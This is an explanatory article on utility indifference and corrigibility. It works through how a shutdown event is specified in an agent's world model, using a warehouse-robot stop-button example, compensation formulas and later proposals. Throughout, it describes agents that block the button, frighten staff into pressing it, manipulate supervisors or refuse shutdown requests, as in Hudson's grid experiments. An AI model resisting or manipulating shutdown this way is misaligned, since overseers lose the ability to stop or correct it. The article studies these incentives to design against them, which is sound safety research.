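# Specifying the Shutdown Event in an Agent's World Model

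## What is indifference to shutdown, and why does it need a modelled event?

An agent is indifferent to shutdown when it expects the same utility whether or not a particular event, the one by which people mean to switch it off, takes place. Such an agent gains nothing by making that event more or less likely, so it has no reason to guard its off-switch or to press it. The idea is part of research on making AI systems corrigible, meaning that they cooperate when their makers try to correct them or turn them off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) develops the idea in a small formal model, using a technique of co-author Stuart Armstrong. Most later work on the problem starts from that version.

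The construction takes two utility functions, some probabilities and an event. The first two are standard in decision theory, but the event is harder to specify because the designers have to define it in terms of the agent's own world model.

### A robot with a stop button

Suppose a robot carries parcels in a warehouse. Pressing a stop button on a pillar sends the robot a radio signal. The robot chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Its utility function assigns a number to each way the shift could turn out, in this case the number of parcels delivered. To calculate an action's expected utility, the robot multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, then adds up the products. An action with a 0.8 chance of delivering 100 parcels and a 0.2 chance of delivering none has an expected utility of 80.

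The probabilities come from the robot's world model, its representation of how the warehouse works. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines such a model by the states the world can be in, the actions and observations open to the agent, how likely each state is after an action, and how likely each observation is in a state. The robot has no direct access to the state. It gets observations, such as camera images, wheel readings and radio signals, and its history is the sequence of its observations and actions so far. Anything it has to infer from the history is a latent variable, which might include whether a parcel is fragile. Whether a person's hand is on the red button is also a latent variable, because the robot receives only a signal.

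In ordinary talk, "shutdown" can mean any of three things. The trigger event is the real-world event that the designers intend as the switch, here the press of the button. The modelled event is whatever the robot's utility function treats as that press in its world model. The shutdown outcome is the state in which the robot and any programs or machines it has started have all stopped. Indifference here means indifference to the modelled event.

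### Why the robot would interfere with the button

Suppose the robot cares only about parcels, and deliveries stop if somebody presses the button. If the robot's model is good enough to predict this, and the robot can make a press less likely, it will expect more parcels if it does so. This gives it a reason to prevent a press even without a separate wish to survive. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the point, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Adding a stop routine to the software doesn't help. *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains that an agent that can edit its own code and still counts only parcels has a reason to delete the routine.

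So the designers might write shutdown into the utility function and reward the robot for stopping after a button press. The size of the reward then becomes a problem. Suppose the robot can choose among three ways of starting its shift, and a press replaces the parcel count with a fixed reward for stopping.

| First action | Parcels if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected utility, reward of 10 | Expected utility, reward of 150 |
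|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just work | 100 | 0.2 | 82 | 110 |
| Park a pallet in front of the button | 95 | 0.1 | 86.5 | 100.5 |
| Drive recklessly near staff | 90 | 0.6 | 42 | 126 |

In this example, the robot does best by obstructing the button with the pallet when the reward is 10, and by driving recklessly to frighten people into pressing it when the reward is 150. Obstructing the button beats honest work whenever the reward is below 55, and reckless driving beats honest work whenever the reward is above 110. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that for any act that does worse under the ordinary goal, a low enough reward makes it worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a press, and a high enough reward makes it worthwhile if it raises that chance. They regard the incentive to raise the chance as potentially very dangerous, since an agent that cannot reach its own button might do deliberate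 harm to get someone else to press it.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) reaches a similar result without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Under a few conditions on its preferences, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. The probabilities in the proof are the agent's own beliefs, so an agent that wants the button unpressed but mistakes a light switch for it would try to stop people from using the light switch.

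Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes how widely the motive to resist shutdown arises. An agent may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for what people want, count in favour of stopping. Thorstad adds that a request to stop is evidence that carrying on would go badly, so an agent that considers this may prefer shutdown. Both points seem right for agents that have such goals. The parcel robot has no such goals, and indifference is meant for designers who cannot be sure they gave the agent the right goal. Soares and colleagues describe the ordinary utility function in their model as "potentially flawed, and therefore untrusted".

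Experiments with very simple agents give some evidence for both motives. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, trained agents to cross a small grid to a goal, past a tile that usually sent a shutdown request. With a standard training method, 78% of the trained agents refused the request and about 6% accepted it. When Hudson removed the option to refuse, 62.5% detoured to push a button that disabled the requests. The opposite motive appeared in a second experiment, about picking fruit, where agents with a large reward for accepting a change of goal often ignored ripe fruit beside them and went after the fruit that would trigger the change. It did not appear in the first experiment, where agents with a large reward for shutdown should in theory have stepped back onto the tile until a request came, but instead walked on to the goal. Only about 9% of them accepted shutdown at all,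 so they had probably not learned much about the reward in training.

### The three-step model

A fixed reward of 100 would work for the three actions in the table, since it equals what the robot can get by working undisturbed. But the margin for error shrinks as the robot loses fewer deliveries by interfering. If parking the pallet meant delivering half a parcel less instead of five, any reward below 95.5 would make it worthwhile. The right reward also depends on how many parcels the robot can deliver. If a large order comes in before the shift, the robot might be able to deliver 200 parcels by just working, or 195 if it first parks the pallet. With the reward still at 100, just working is worth 180 and parking the pallet first is worth 185.5, so the robot would park the pallet.

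What the designers need is a reward that adjusts itself. Soares and colleagues build one in a model with three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action, a1.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o. Some of the possible observations form a set called Press, and an observation in that set indicates that someone has pressed the button.
3. The agent takes a last action, a2.

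In this small setting, the agent's world model consists only of the probability of each observation after each first action. For the robot, a1 is how it starts the shift, o is what it receives by radio, and a2 is either making more deliveries or halting.

There are two utility functions to combine. U_N covers normal operation, which for the robot means parcels. U_S rewards proper shutdown. Soares and colleagues simply assume that somebody can supply U_S, and they say that this is unrealistic, because safe shutdown is hard to define. The combined function is:

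U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2), if o is not in Press

U(a1, o, a2) = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1), if o is in Press

The extra piece, f(a1), is the compensation term:

f(a1) = E[U_N | not Press; a1] − E[U_S | Press; a1]

Here E[U_N | not Press; a1] is the normal utility the agent expects if it takes action a1 and then makes an observation outside Press. The other expectation is the shutdown utility it expects if the observation is in Press. The first part of the term adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, which removes the reason to prevent one. The second part subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, which removes the reason to cause one.

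The designers can work out f, although its definition looks circular because the expected value of U_S depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. When the agent chooses a2, its first action is in the past, so f(a1) is a constant. Adding the same constant to every option leaves their order unchanged, so after a press the agent picks whatever U_S ranks highest, and the designers can calculate f from that choice. The agent therefore shuts down after a press, so far as U_S rewards doing so.

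### What the compensated robot maximises

In the table, with the original order and a U_S worth 10 for a proper halt, the compensation if the robot just works is 100 − 10 = 90. It then gets 10 + 90 = 100 if there is a press and 100 if there isn't. For the pallet, the compensation is 85 and both branches are worth 95. For reckless driving, it is 80 and both are worth 90. The expected utilities are therefore 100, 95 and 90 whatever the chances of a press, so the robot just works.

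The general result takes two lines. The expected utility of a first action is an average over the two branches:

E[U; a1] = P(not Press; a1) × E[U_N | not Press; a1] + P(Press; a1) × (E[U_S | Press; a1] + f(a1))

Put in the definition of f, and the bracket at the end becomes E[U_N | not Press; a1], the same quantity that already stands in the other branch. The two probabilities add up to one, so, provided that neither is zero:

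E[U; a1] = E[U_N | not Press; a1]

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an informal explanation of the 2015 results, illustrates this with a casino game. A gambler splits $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss determines which box the gambler keeps. Before the toss, the attendant tops up the blue box to match the red one. The gambler should therefore put all $100 in the red box and ignore the coin.

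The robot chooses its first action exactly as an agent that counted only parcels would if it were sure that no press was coming. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), which restates the method as a short algorithm, describes the agent as in effect assuming that a shutdown instruction cannot occur. The robot's forecasts can still be accurate. It may know that the chance of a press is 20%, but that doesn't affect how it ranks its options.

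Indifference does not quite guarantee that the robot leaves the button alone. The robot will not give up a parcel to change the odds of a press, but if changing them loses no parcels, it has no preference between doing so and not. The compensation also cancels only the value of changing the odds. If the pillar with the button on it blocks the shortest route to the loading bay, knocking it down means more parcels even assuming nobody presses the button, so the robot has a reason to do it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates a similar case with an agent that makes cars. When the agent's ordinary goal itself rewards pressing or disabling the button, the balancing term does not cancel that incentive. Among its other known faults, the construction gives the agent a motive to place bets on the button and no motive to make newly built machines obey it.

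### Press is an input

The set Press determines which utility function applies and fixes both expectations in the compensation term, and the quantity the agent ends up maximising is conditional on the complement of Press. The derivation does not specify which observations belong to Press, so the designers choose them by hand. Other treatments have the same gap in a different notation. Carey and Everitt start from a variable H for the human's request, Arbital from a switch S, and Armstrong and O'Rourke from an event X.

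The proof holds even if Press is a badly chosen set. If Press contained the observations in which rain is falling on the loading bay, the robot would become indifferent to rain. It would halt in wet weather and still have all its original reasons to obstruct the red button.

The agent's own model must also be able to represent the event, because the compensation has to balance the agent's own probabilities. Armstrong and O'Rourke state that where the agent's estimate of the world model differs from the true one, the calculations have to use the agent's estimate. A designer can point at the red button on the pillar, but the utility function needs something inside the model to represent it. In the three-step model, that something is a set of observations. It could instead be a latent variable, such as the worker's decision to stop the robot, or a chance event, as in Armstrong's first proposal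 of 2010. In each case, the model may be wrong about when the event has happened.

Even with an accurate model and a sensible choice of Press, the guarantee covers only what Press contains. Suppose Press contains exactly the radio signals that the red button sends, and a supervisor who cannot reach the pillar goes to cut the power at the charging station instead. No signal in Press arrives, so U_N still applies and the robot gets no compensation. It expects to lose the rest of the day's parcels, so it has the same reason to block the way to the charging station that it once had to block the button.

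## How is the event written into a world model, and what does an error cost?

The three-step model writes the event as a set of observations. This works for a radio signal, which the robot either receives or doesn't, but not for a hand on a button, which the robot never observes directly. Armstrong and O'Rourke use an indicator function, which is more general and covers both cases.

### From an event to a number

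Consider every complete history the robot could have by the end of a shift. An indicator function gives each one a number from 0 to 1, the probability that the event happened in it. For the event "the radio signal arrived at noon", the number is 1 on every history with a signal at noon and 0 on all the others. Partway through the shift, the robot can work out how likely the event is by averaging over the ways the shift might still go:

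I(h) = Σ P(h_n | h, π) × I(h_n)

Here h is the history so far, h_n is a complete history, and π is the robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The probabilities come from the robot's world model, and the sum runs over all complete histories.

The robot usually uses Bayes' rule to give an event in the hidden state an indicator between 0 and 1. Suppose its model gives a button press a probability of 0.2, and the signal gets through after nine presses in ten and never arrives without a press. If the signal arrives, the indicator for "somebody pressed the button" is 1. If the radio stays silent all shift, either nobody pressed (probability 0.8) or somebody pressed and the signal got lost (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), so the indicator is 0.02/0.82, or about 0.024.

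Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is a robot that gives out wristbands and drinks meant only for mature guests. Half the guests are mature, and a guest's looks indicate correctly whether they are mature two times in three. A human checks the ID of one guest in a hundred, corrects any mistake and penalizes the robot for it. Suppose a guest looks mature, the robot hands over a wristband and no penalty follows. The probability that the guest is mature rises very slightly, from 2/3 to 200/299, because a check might have exposed a mistake. The probability that the guest is mature and a human checked is only 2/299. The robot can't observe a check that finds no mistake, so it can only estimate whether one took place.

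A fair coin toss that nobody observes has the value 1/2 on every history. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that designers can assign that value without adding a coin to the world model. This is convenient, but it means an event can enter the utility function even though nothing in the model corresponds to it.

Hudson instead uses a function of the world state that equals 1 if somebody sent an update signal through a designated channel during the agent's last action, and 0 otherwise. Hudson's agents choose actions based on the full state, so they don't have to estimate whether a hidden press occurred.

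### Events that the robot cannot make more or less likely

An event is unriggable if, at every history, its expected probability is the same whatever policy the robot follows from then on. Rain over the warehouse is unriggable, but a press of the red button is riggable because the robot can halve the probability of a press by parking a pallet in front of the button.

If a reward depends only on an unriggable event, the robot cannot gain by changing the event's probability, and the designers don't need a compensation term to remove that motive. Armstrong and O'Rourke show how to build an unriggable event from a riggable one. The designers choose a default policy, such as just working. For each state the world might have started in, the model gives the probability that somebody would press the button if the robot followed the default. The robot then weights these probabilities by how likely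 each starting state is, given its history:

I(h) = Σ P(press | default policy, starting state s) × P(s | h)

The robot's actual policy appears in neither factor. The robot can learn about the starting state through its actions, but it cannot change that state. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) proves that, for any finite number of steps, designers can rewrite a world model so that all its randomness lies in the starting state. In the rewritten model, a supervisor's sudden decision at three o'clock was already settled, though unknown, when the shift began.

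The drawback is that the new event differs from the actual press. Suppose the supervisor would have let the robot work all day, but presses the button because the robot drove into a shelf. Under the default policy there would have been no collision and no press, so the new event has probably not happened. A robot that halts only for that event would keep working.

The robot's experience also may not show what would have happened under the default policy. Armstrong compares models in which an agent takes one of two actions, each with two equally likely results. In one model, the two actions' results are independent. In another, a hidden starting state determines both. An agent that acts once cannot tell these models apart, because they give the same probabilities for everything it can see. But after acting, an agent with the second model can infer exactly what the other action would have produced,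 while an agent with the first still thinks both results equally likely. Similarly, a robot that has parked the pallet and seen no press may have no evidence about whether the supervisor would otherwise have pressed.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) applies the idea to agents that learn what to value, and defines a stricter property, "uninfluenceable". A learning process has this property if the correct answer is a fact about the environment that the agent's actions can reveal but not change. In the paper's example, a mother and father already agree on the right reward function, so asking either of them only tells the agent what it is. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable event can still depend on what the agent does. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether a signal goes out, and the robot can swap two wires so that tails sends the signal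 instead of heads. The probability of a signal is 1/2 either way, so the event is unriggable, but for any given toss, swapping the wires changes whether the signal goes out.

### Events that the model cannot tell apart

Two different events can have the same indicator function. In the wristband example, "the robot hands over a drink" and "the guest gets a drink" do, because guests in that model can get drinks only from the robot. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain in an appendix that an indicator function therefore stands for an event and every other event indistinguishable from it in the model. They often treat the function as basic and the event as secondary.

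This limits what the designers can specify about shutdown. Suppose that, in the parcel robot's model, pressing the button always sends a signal and nothing else does. Then "somebody pressed the button", "the transmitter fired" and "the receiver picked up a signal" all have the same indicator function. The designers will write the same utility function whether they mean the press or the signal. But if the transmitter's battery dies in the real warehouse, pressing the button no longer sends a signal. The robot then keeps working after a press, even though it is maximising its utility function correctly.

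At the extreme, the robot has no receiver, and presses leave no other trace in its history. If its actions don't affect presses either, the indicator for a press is 0.2 on every history. A weighted coin that lands heads one time in five has the same indicator. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that designers can always use a coin like this as the event if they lack a more natural one.

More experience doesn't necessarily help the robot find the right model. Suppose that in one model the probability of a press is 0.2 per shift and the radio loses a tenth of the signals, while in another the probability is 0.18 and the radio loses none. Both models predict a signal in 18% of shifts. If a lost signal leaves no other trace, no series of actions and observations could show the robot which model is right. But on a silent shift, the probability that the button was pressed is 0.024 under the first model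 and zero under the second. To tell the models apart, the robot would need another source of evidence from the designers, such as a camera pointed at the button.

### Whose model to calculate with

The designers have to calculate the compensation using the agent's own world model, even if that model is mistaken, because the agent uses its own forecasts to compare the branches with and without a press. Suppose the robot expects to deliver 120 parcels if it works undisturbed, but the true figure is 100. Halting is worth 10. If the designers use the true figure, they will set the compensation at 90, so the robot expects 100 after a press and 120 without one. With a 0.2 chance of a press, its expected utility is 116, and it would give up as many as 4 parcels to prevent presses. If the designers use the robot's mistaken forecast instead, they will set the compensation at 110, so the robot expects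 120 in both branches and has no motive to prevent presses.

The forecast can also change while the agent runs. Soares and colleagues note that, in models with many steps, the designers therefore need a separate compensation term for every partial history.

A wrong forecast about parcels need not disturb indifference, and neither need a wrong belief about the radio, but the latter can still cause trouble for the people at the button. If the robot models the radio as perfect when it actually loses a tenth of the signals, the two branches will balance in the robot's calculations, and it will see no reason to test the radio. If it models a perfect radio as faulty, it may predict a loss that doesn't exist and act to avoid it.

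### What a miss costs the robot

The size of that loss depends on what happens after a miss. The following illustrative figures use the formula from Soares and colleagues. The task is worth 100 if the robot finishes it and 10 if somebody halts the robot from outside. The probability of a press is 0.2, and the model misses a share m of presses. The modelled event is a registered signal. The button also has a separate wire that cuts power to the motors, so a press halts the robot whether or not the model registers it. For now, there are no false alarms.

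Under the formula, the robot ranks its first actions by the normal utility it expects if it registers no press. Shifts without a press have a probability of 0.8 and are worth 100. Shifts with a missed press have a probability of 0.2m and are worth 10, and because the model registered nothing, the robot gets no compensation for them. The average is:

value = (0.8 × 100 + 0.2m × 10) / (0.8 + 0.2m) = (80 + 2m) / (0.8 + 0.2m)

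| Share of presses missed | Value to the robot | Most it would pay to prevent all presses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 97.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 |
| 1 | 82 | 18 |

When the model misses every press, the compensation never applies. The value is then 82, the same as for the uncompensated robot that just works and gets a reward of 10 for stopping.

More generally, let p be the probability of a press, V the value of a finished task and L the value of a halted one. The robot would pay up to

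pm(V − L) / (1 − p + pm)

to prevent presses. The fraction pm/(1 − p + pm) is the probability that somebody pressed, given that the model registered nothing, which is the 0.024 from the silent shift when m is 0.1. The formula multiplies this by the loss from being halted, V − L. The fraction grows quickly when presses are common. If p is 0.8 and m is still 0.1, it is about 0.29, and the robot would pay up to 25.7. This means that the same faulty radio does more damage to indifference when people are more likely to want the robot off.

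Perfect recognition is worth the same amount to the robot, because it also raises the value to 100. When m is 0.1, the robot would give up as much as 2.2 in value for a radio that never misses a signal. That motive is useful, but the robot will choose whichever remedy loses fewer parcels, so if a repair means losing two parcels and blocking the button completely means losing one, it will block the button.

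A different compensation term can make rare failures much more expensive. *Indifference utility functions* describes an agent that should switch from a utility function u to another, v, after a press. The switch has a small chance ε of failing. The agent's utility is:

(1 − I_Press × I_switch) × u + I_Press × I_switch × (v + C)

The product of the two indicator functions is 1 only if somebody presses and the switch succeeds. The compensation C is the u expected after a press whose switch fails, minus the v expected after a press whose switch succeeds. A successful press is therefore worth as much to the robot as a failed one would have been. If a failed press leaves the robot working undisturbed, that value is 100, and the robot has no reason to prevent presses. If staff respond to a failed press by cutting the power, the value is 10. The robot's expected value is then 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10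 = 82, and it would give up as much as 18 to prevent presses, however small ε is. Under the 2015 formula, the loss falls towards zero as misses become rarer.

### A robot that only stops itself

Without the wire that cuts the power, the robot halts only when its own model registers the press. After a miss, it keeps working and finishes the task, which is worth 100. Every shift without a registered press is then worth 100, so their average is also 100 for any value of m.

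A miss no longer reduces the robot's value, so the robot will give up nothing to prevent presses or to keep its recognition accurate. With m at 0.1, it works through a press in 2% of shifts. With m close to 1, it does so in almost 20% of shifts, and its value is still 100. It would not give up half a parcel to replace a dying battery in the radio. Removing the wire takes away the robot's reason to block the button, but also its reason to maintain the radio.

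This agrees with a theorem by Soares and colleagues about an agent choosing between two first actions. If one action is better under the normal utility function by any margin, the agent takes it, no matter how much worse it is under the shutdown utility function. They conclude that the agent places no value on being able to tell whether the button has been pressed. This also raises the question of whether the agent would degrade that ability for a small gain.

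In other designs, the agent does value recognising the instruction. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* describes an agent that treats the state of the button as a constant of nature which no action can change. It will accept a small penalty to find out whether somebody has pressed the button, or to fix a circuit breaker. Carey and Everitt describe a similar agent, which adds its normal utility in a world where the instruction is fixed as "continue" to its shutdown utility in a world where the instruction is fixed as "stop". Suppose that failing to stop lowers shutdown utility by 200 and the radio misses a tenth of presses. The robot then loses 20 on average in the "stop" world, so it would give up as much as 20 in utility for a perfect radio. It would give up nothing to prevent presses, since both instructions are fixed. However, the agent in *Stop buttons and causal graphs* ignores a human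 hand moving towards the button, and might press the button by accident if the button were in its way.

### Using the press itself as the event

Designers could also make the robot's utility depend on the hidden press and treat the signal only as evidence. In Carey and Everitt's version of the indifference method, the agent chooses its last action to maximise a mixture of normal and shutdown utility, weighted by the probability it assigns to having been told to stop. On a shift with no signal, our robot assigns a probability of 0.024 to a press. Suppose that it delivers 100 parcels if it keeps working and none if it halts, and that it incurs a penalty if it keeps working after a press. If the penalty is below about 4,000, the robot will keep working on a shift with no signal. If the penalty is higher, it will halt on every shift, with or without a signal.

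Carey and Everitt's proof that the method produces obedience uses a penalty high enough to rule out every policy that sometimes continues after a stop request. If the radio can lose a request and nothing else can stop the robot, the only policy left is to halt every time, whether or not the robot receives a request. The designers therefore have to accept some missed requests or give the robot better evidence of whether a request was made.

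### False alarms

When the modelled event is again the registered signal, the model may also register a press in a share f of the shifts when nobody presses. If there are no misses, every shift without a registered press is free of presses, and the robot's value stays at 100. With f at 0.1, the robot halts for no reason in 8% of shifts. It won't give up anything to avoid this, because the compensation covers a false alarm just as it covers a real press.

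If there are misses as well, and a press halts the robot from outside, the robot would pay up to

pm(V − L) / ((1 − p)(1 − f) + pm)

to prevent presses. With m at 0.1, this sum is 2.2 if f is zero, 2.4 if f is 0.1 and 4.3 if f is 0.5. False alarms take good shifts out of the average, so the missed presses that remain count for more. For the robot that only stops itself, the value is 100 whatever the rates of both errors.

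When the modelled event is the hidden press, false alarms lower the robot's expected utility. The robot ranks its first actions by the normal utility it expects if nobody really presses, and that average includes the shifts when it halts by mistake. Suppose it halts at every signal, and halting early leaves the task worth 10. If f is 0.1, its expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91, so it would sacrifice up to 9 units of utility to eliminate false alarms. Missed presses don't enter this average, so it would sacrifice nothing to eliminate them.

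All these calculations assume that recognition errors are independent of how well the shift would otherwise have gone. If they aren't, errors can even increase the robot's value. Suppose the modelled event is again the registered signal, there are no misses, and half the shifts without a press are worth 150 and half are worth 50. Storms slow the deliveries and also disturb the radio, causing false alarms in half the bad shifts and none of the good ones. Among shifts with no registered press, good ones now outnumber bad ones two to one, and the robot's value rises from 100 to 116.7. The robot would give up as much as 16.7 in value to keep the interference.

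Real presses can have the same effect, even if the agent recognises every one. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The coin then lands heads in every case without a press, so the agent's expected utility is 10, and it builds the arm.

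## Which link between the human decision and the halted machine should be named?

When a supervisor stops the parcel robot, six things happen in turn:

1. The supervisor judges that the robot should stop.
2. The supervisor tries to press the red button.
3. The button goes down.
4. The transmitter sends a radio signal.
5. The robot receives the signal.
6. The robot halts.

The designers could use any of these six events as the modelled event. On most shifts either all six happen or none does. The choice matters when the chain breaks partway, or when it starts partway, as when a trolley rolls into the button.

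### What each choice covers

The 2015 formula counts only the normal utility expected if the modelled event does not occur. The robot therefore gains nothing by preventing stops that occur with the event, but it still loses parcels to any stop that occurs without it. The table applies this rule to each link for a robot that halts whenever it receives a signal or loses power.

| Modelled event | Stops the robot gains nothing by preventing | Stops it still gains by preventing |
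|---|---|---|
| Judgement that the robot should stop | Deliberate stops, by button or by power cut | Accidental presses, radio interference |
| Attempt to press | Stops that follow an attempt, including a power cut after a failed one | Accidental presses, radio interference, power cuts without an attempt |
| Button press | Deliberate and accidental presses | Radio interference, power cuts without a press |
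| Signal sent | Presses that set off the transmitter, transmitter faults | Interference that the receiver takes for a signal, power cuts without a signal |
| Signal received | Everything that reaches the robot by radio | Power cuts without a signal, including those after a lost signal |
| Halt | Every stop | None |

Naming an early event covers deliberate stops by any route but leaves the robot a reason to prevent accidental ones. Suppose the designers name the attempt, and trolleys knock the button in 5% of the shifts when nobody tries to press it. If a full shift is worth 100 parcels and a halted one is worth 10, the robot expects 95.5 parcels when nobody tries. It would give up as much as 4.5 parcels to fit a locked cover over the button, which would also keep the supervisor out. If the designers name the received signal instead, the robot has no use for the cover, but it will still want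 to block the way to the charging station.

Naming the halt also covers breakdowns, so it doesn't solve both problems as it seems to. Suppose a steep ramp lets the robot deliver 110 parcels, with a 30% chance that it tips over early and the shift is worth only 10. The average is 80, less than the 100 it gets on the flat route. But a robot that is indifferent to halting counts only the shifts in which it stays upright, so it takes the ramp. It also expects the same utility from halting as from carrying on, so a stop signal gives it no reason to halt.

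### The received signal and people's habits

Soares and colleagues named the observation, the fifth link. That choice covers interference with the button and the radio, but it doesn't fully protect the supervisor's judgement. Suppose half the shifts would be worth 150 parcels and half 50, and the supervisor presses the button in half of the good shifts because fast driving looks alarming. Good shifts then make up only a third of those without a signal, and the robot's value is 83.3 parcels. If the supervisor stopped finding fast driving alarming, the value would be 100, so the robot would give up as much as 16.7 parcels to change the supervisor's mind.

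Soares and colleagues describe the same incentive in general terms. If an agent realises that people would try to shut it down after what it regards as very good news, it has a reason to modify the programmers so that they wouldn't. Moving the event to another link doesn't remove the incentive, because the formula still conditions on the event not happening. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might work better than conditioning.

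### The button or the signal?

A design from 2024 uses counterfactuals in this way. Its three aims, which Tom Everitt quotes in a forum comment as tom4everitt, are that the agent shouldn't want to manipulate the button, should respond to it, and should want any agents it builds to behave likewise. The agent consists of two subagents, and each can veto any action. If either uses its veto, the agent takes a default action. The subagents maximise different quantities:

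First subagent: E[U_N | do(button unpressed), observations]

Second subagent: E[U_S | do(button pressed), observations]

The operator "do" sets the button's state directly, regardless of its normal causes. The first subagent therefore calculates as if the button will stay up no matter what anybody does, and the second as if it will go down. Each is sure of its own outcome, so they agree to a bet in which whichever is right takes full control after the button settles. In the example above, the first subagent has no reason to change what alarms the supervisor, because in its calculations an alarmed supervisor doesn't make the button go down.

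One critic asked which link the design should name. If the subagents are certain about the button but not about the signal that reports it, they might manipulate the signal. If the designers name the signal instead, both subagents are certain that the right signal will arrive, so they have no reason to copy the transmitter when the agent copies itself. The button would then have no effect on the copies.

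The reply was that both subagents want an accurate reading of the button. Suppose the sensor is wrong a tenth of the time. The first subagent, certain the button is up, expects to lose a tenth of its shifts to false alarms. The second, certain the button is down, expects the agent to miss a tenth of presses. Both would gain from a better sensor and would want a copy to have one.

This answers the critic if the designers name the button, but not if they name the signal. So in designs of this kind, the named link should come before any equipment the agent is supposed to maintain. Nothing before the named link gets the same protection. Neither subagent needs a person to be able to reach the button, and both would favor putting it in a guarded vault where nobody could cut its wires or block the camera. The inventors accept that the agent would be indifferent if its actions happened to kill the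 operators.

The agent also makes bad bets because it acts as if the state of the button were unrelated to whether a person pressed it. Anyone who knows the two are related can win money from it.

The inventors leave several questions about ontology open. The two subagents have to agree on what counts as a press of the button, or they can't settle their bet. Their idea of a press also has to match the operator's, and "do" has to change what the designers meant it to change. All of this has to stay true as the subagents learn more about the world.

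### A chance event in place of the press

Designers can also choose an event that the agent has no means of influencing. Armstrong's 2010 paper imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An ordinary agent would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong instead makes the agent indifferent to a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, and arranges for the result X = 1 to cause the detonation with very high probability. If u is the original utility function, the new one is:

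v = u, if X = 0 or X never takes place

v = u − U(E1) + U(E0), if X = 1

E is a set of possible worlds with the same history up to X. E1 contains those in which X = 1, E0 contains those in which X = 0, and U is the average utility in each. The correction makes the two averages equal. If the AI decides to defect, it will probably not seize the explosives first, because that would only complicate its plan.

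Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement to a coin toss because the probabilities of its outcomes stay constant, whereas an agent that learns more about a coin may revise the odds. With a coin, the agent might also work out in advance that X = 0 was impossible, and calculating U(E0) would then mean dividing zero by zero. A coin toss in a chaotic environment might still be good enough. Sorting possible worlds into sets with identical histories is a harder problem. Armstrong doubts that people could do this and thinks it could be dangerous to leave it to the AI. But the two averages also match for coarser groups of worlds, so people could make a rough check.

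A quantum measurement isn't one of the six links, so the designers still need to connect it to the supervisor. In a later version, Armstrong adds a very small chance that a quantum event forces the button down and a very small chance that one holds it up. The agent's utility depends only on the worlds where one of these events happens. Suppose each has a one-in-a-million probability. The parcel robot then counts U_S if a quantum event forces the button down, U_N if one holds it up, and nothing otherwise.

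This robot still obeys the supervisor. When a signal arrives, the device can't have held the button up, so the only case that counts is the one in which the device forced it down, and the robot halts. When no signal arrives, the reverse is true and the robot works. If the supervisor presses in 20% of shifts, only about five signals in a million come from the device. The robot knows this, but still chooses its action to suit only those five. It has no reason to park a pallet in front of the button, because a pallet doesn't affect the device.

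Armstrong and O'Rourke set out conditions for such substitutes. Each chance event must be unriggable, and the agent must never be able to rule out both. The event that stands in for a press must never be more probable than the press itself. They show that, under these conditions, an agent certain of the real event will follow the matching reward.

In *The best value indifference method (so far)*, Armstrong acknowledges that the human press and the quantum press "are not really the same". The agent behaves as if a person could never genuinely press the button. But when a quantum event holds the button up, a person trying to press it will notice and may resist. The agent then either gets less reward or manipulates people to avoid the resistance.

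The problem can be large. The robot counts parcels only in worlds where the device holds the button up, so the extreme rarity of these worlds doesn't weaken its incentives. In 20% of them, the supervisor tries to press the button, finds that it won't move and cuts the power, leaving the shift worth 10 parcels. The average is 82, so the robot would give up to 18 parcels to keep the supervisor from wanting to press, the same as a robot with no compensation. The first subagent in the 2024 design has a similar problem because it also plans for a world in which the button stays up even if people push it.

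Armstrong's replacement method doesn't depend on a substitute event. The agent keeps an estimate of which reward is correct, and the method corrects for any action expected to change that estimate. Suppose the robot's estimate that it should stop is 0.2, and parking the pallet would halve the chance of a button press to 0.1. If the robot parks the pallet, its average estimate afterwards must still be 0.2. A press already counts as 1, the maximum, so a shift with no press has to count as 1/9 instead of 0. The robot therefore gives some weight to stopping even when nobody presses the button, and obstructing the button doesn't make stopping count for less. The robot can still learn, because its estimate can change freely when it discovers what the supervisor intends. Armstrong admits that the agent may not end up with exactly the reward people want it to follow.

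### What would have happened under a default policy

Another substitute for the button press is an unriggable event built from a default policy, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call the policy counterfactual. Their example of a wristband robot shows where it works. A robot rewarded for selling drinks to guests with wristbands does best by giving everyone a wristband. This earns it an average of 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to guests who look mature.

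Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore make the reward for drinks depend on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. This default policy can be a poor one, because the robot only has to consider what the checks would show. Actually checking every ID would earn an average of −1, since the robot loses a point for each guest it asks. The robot ends up giving wristbands and drinks to the guests it believes are mature.

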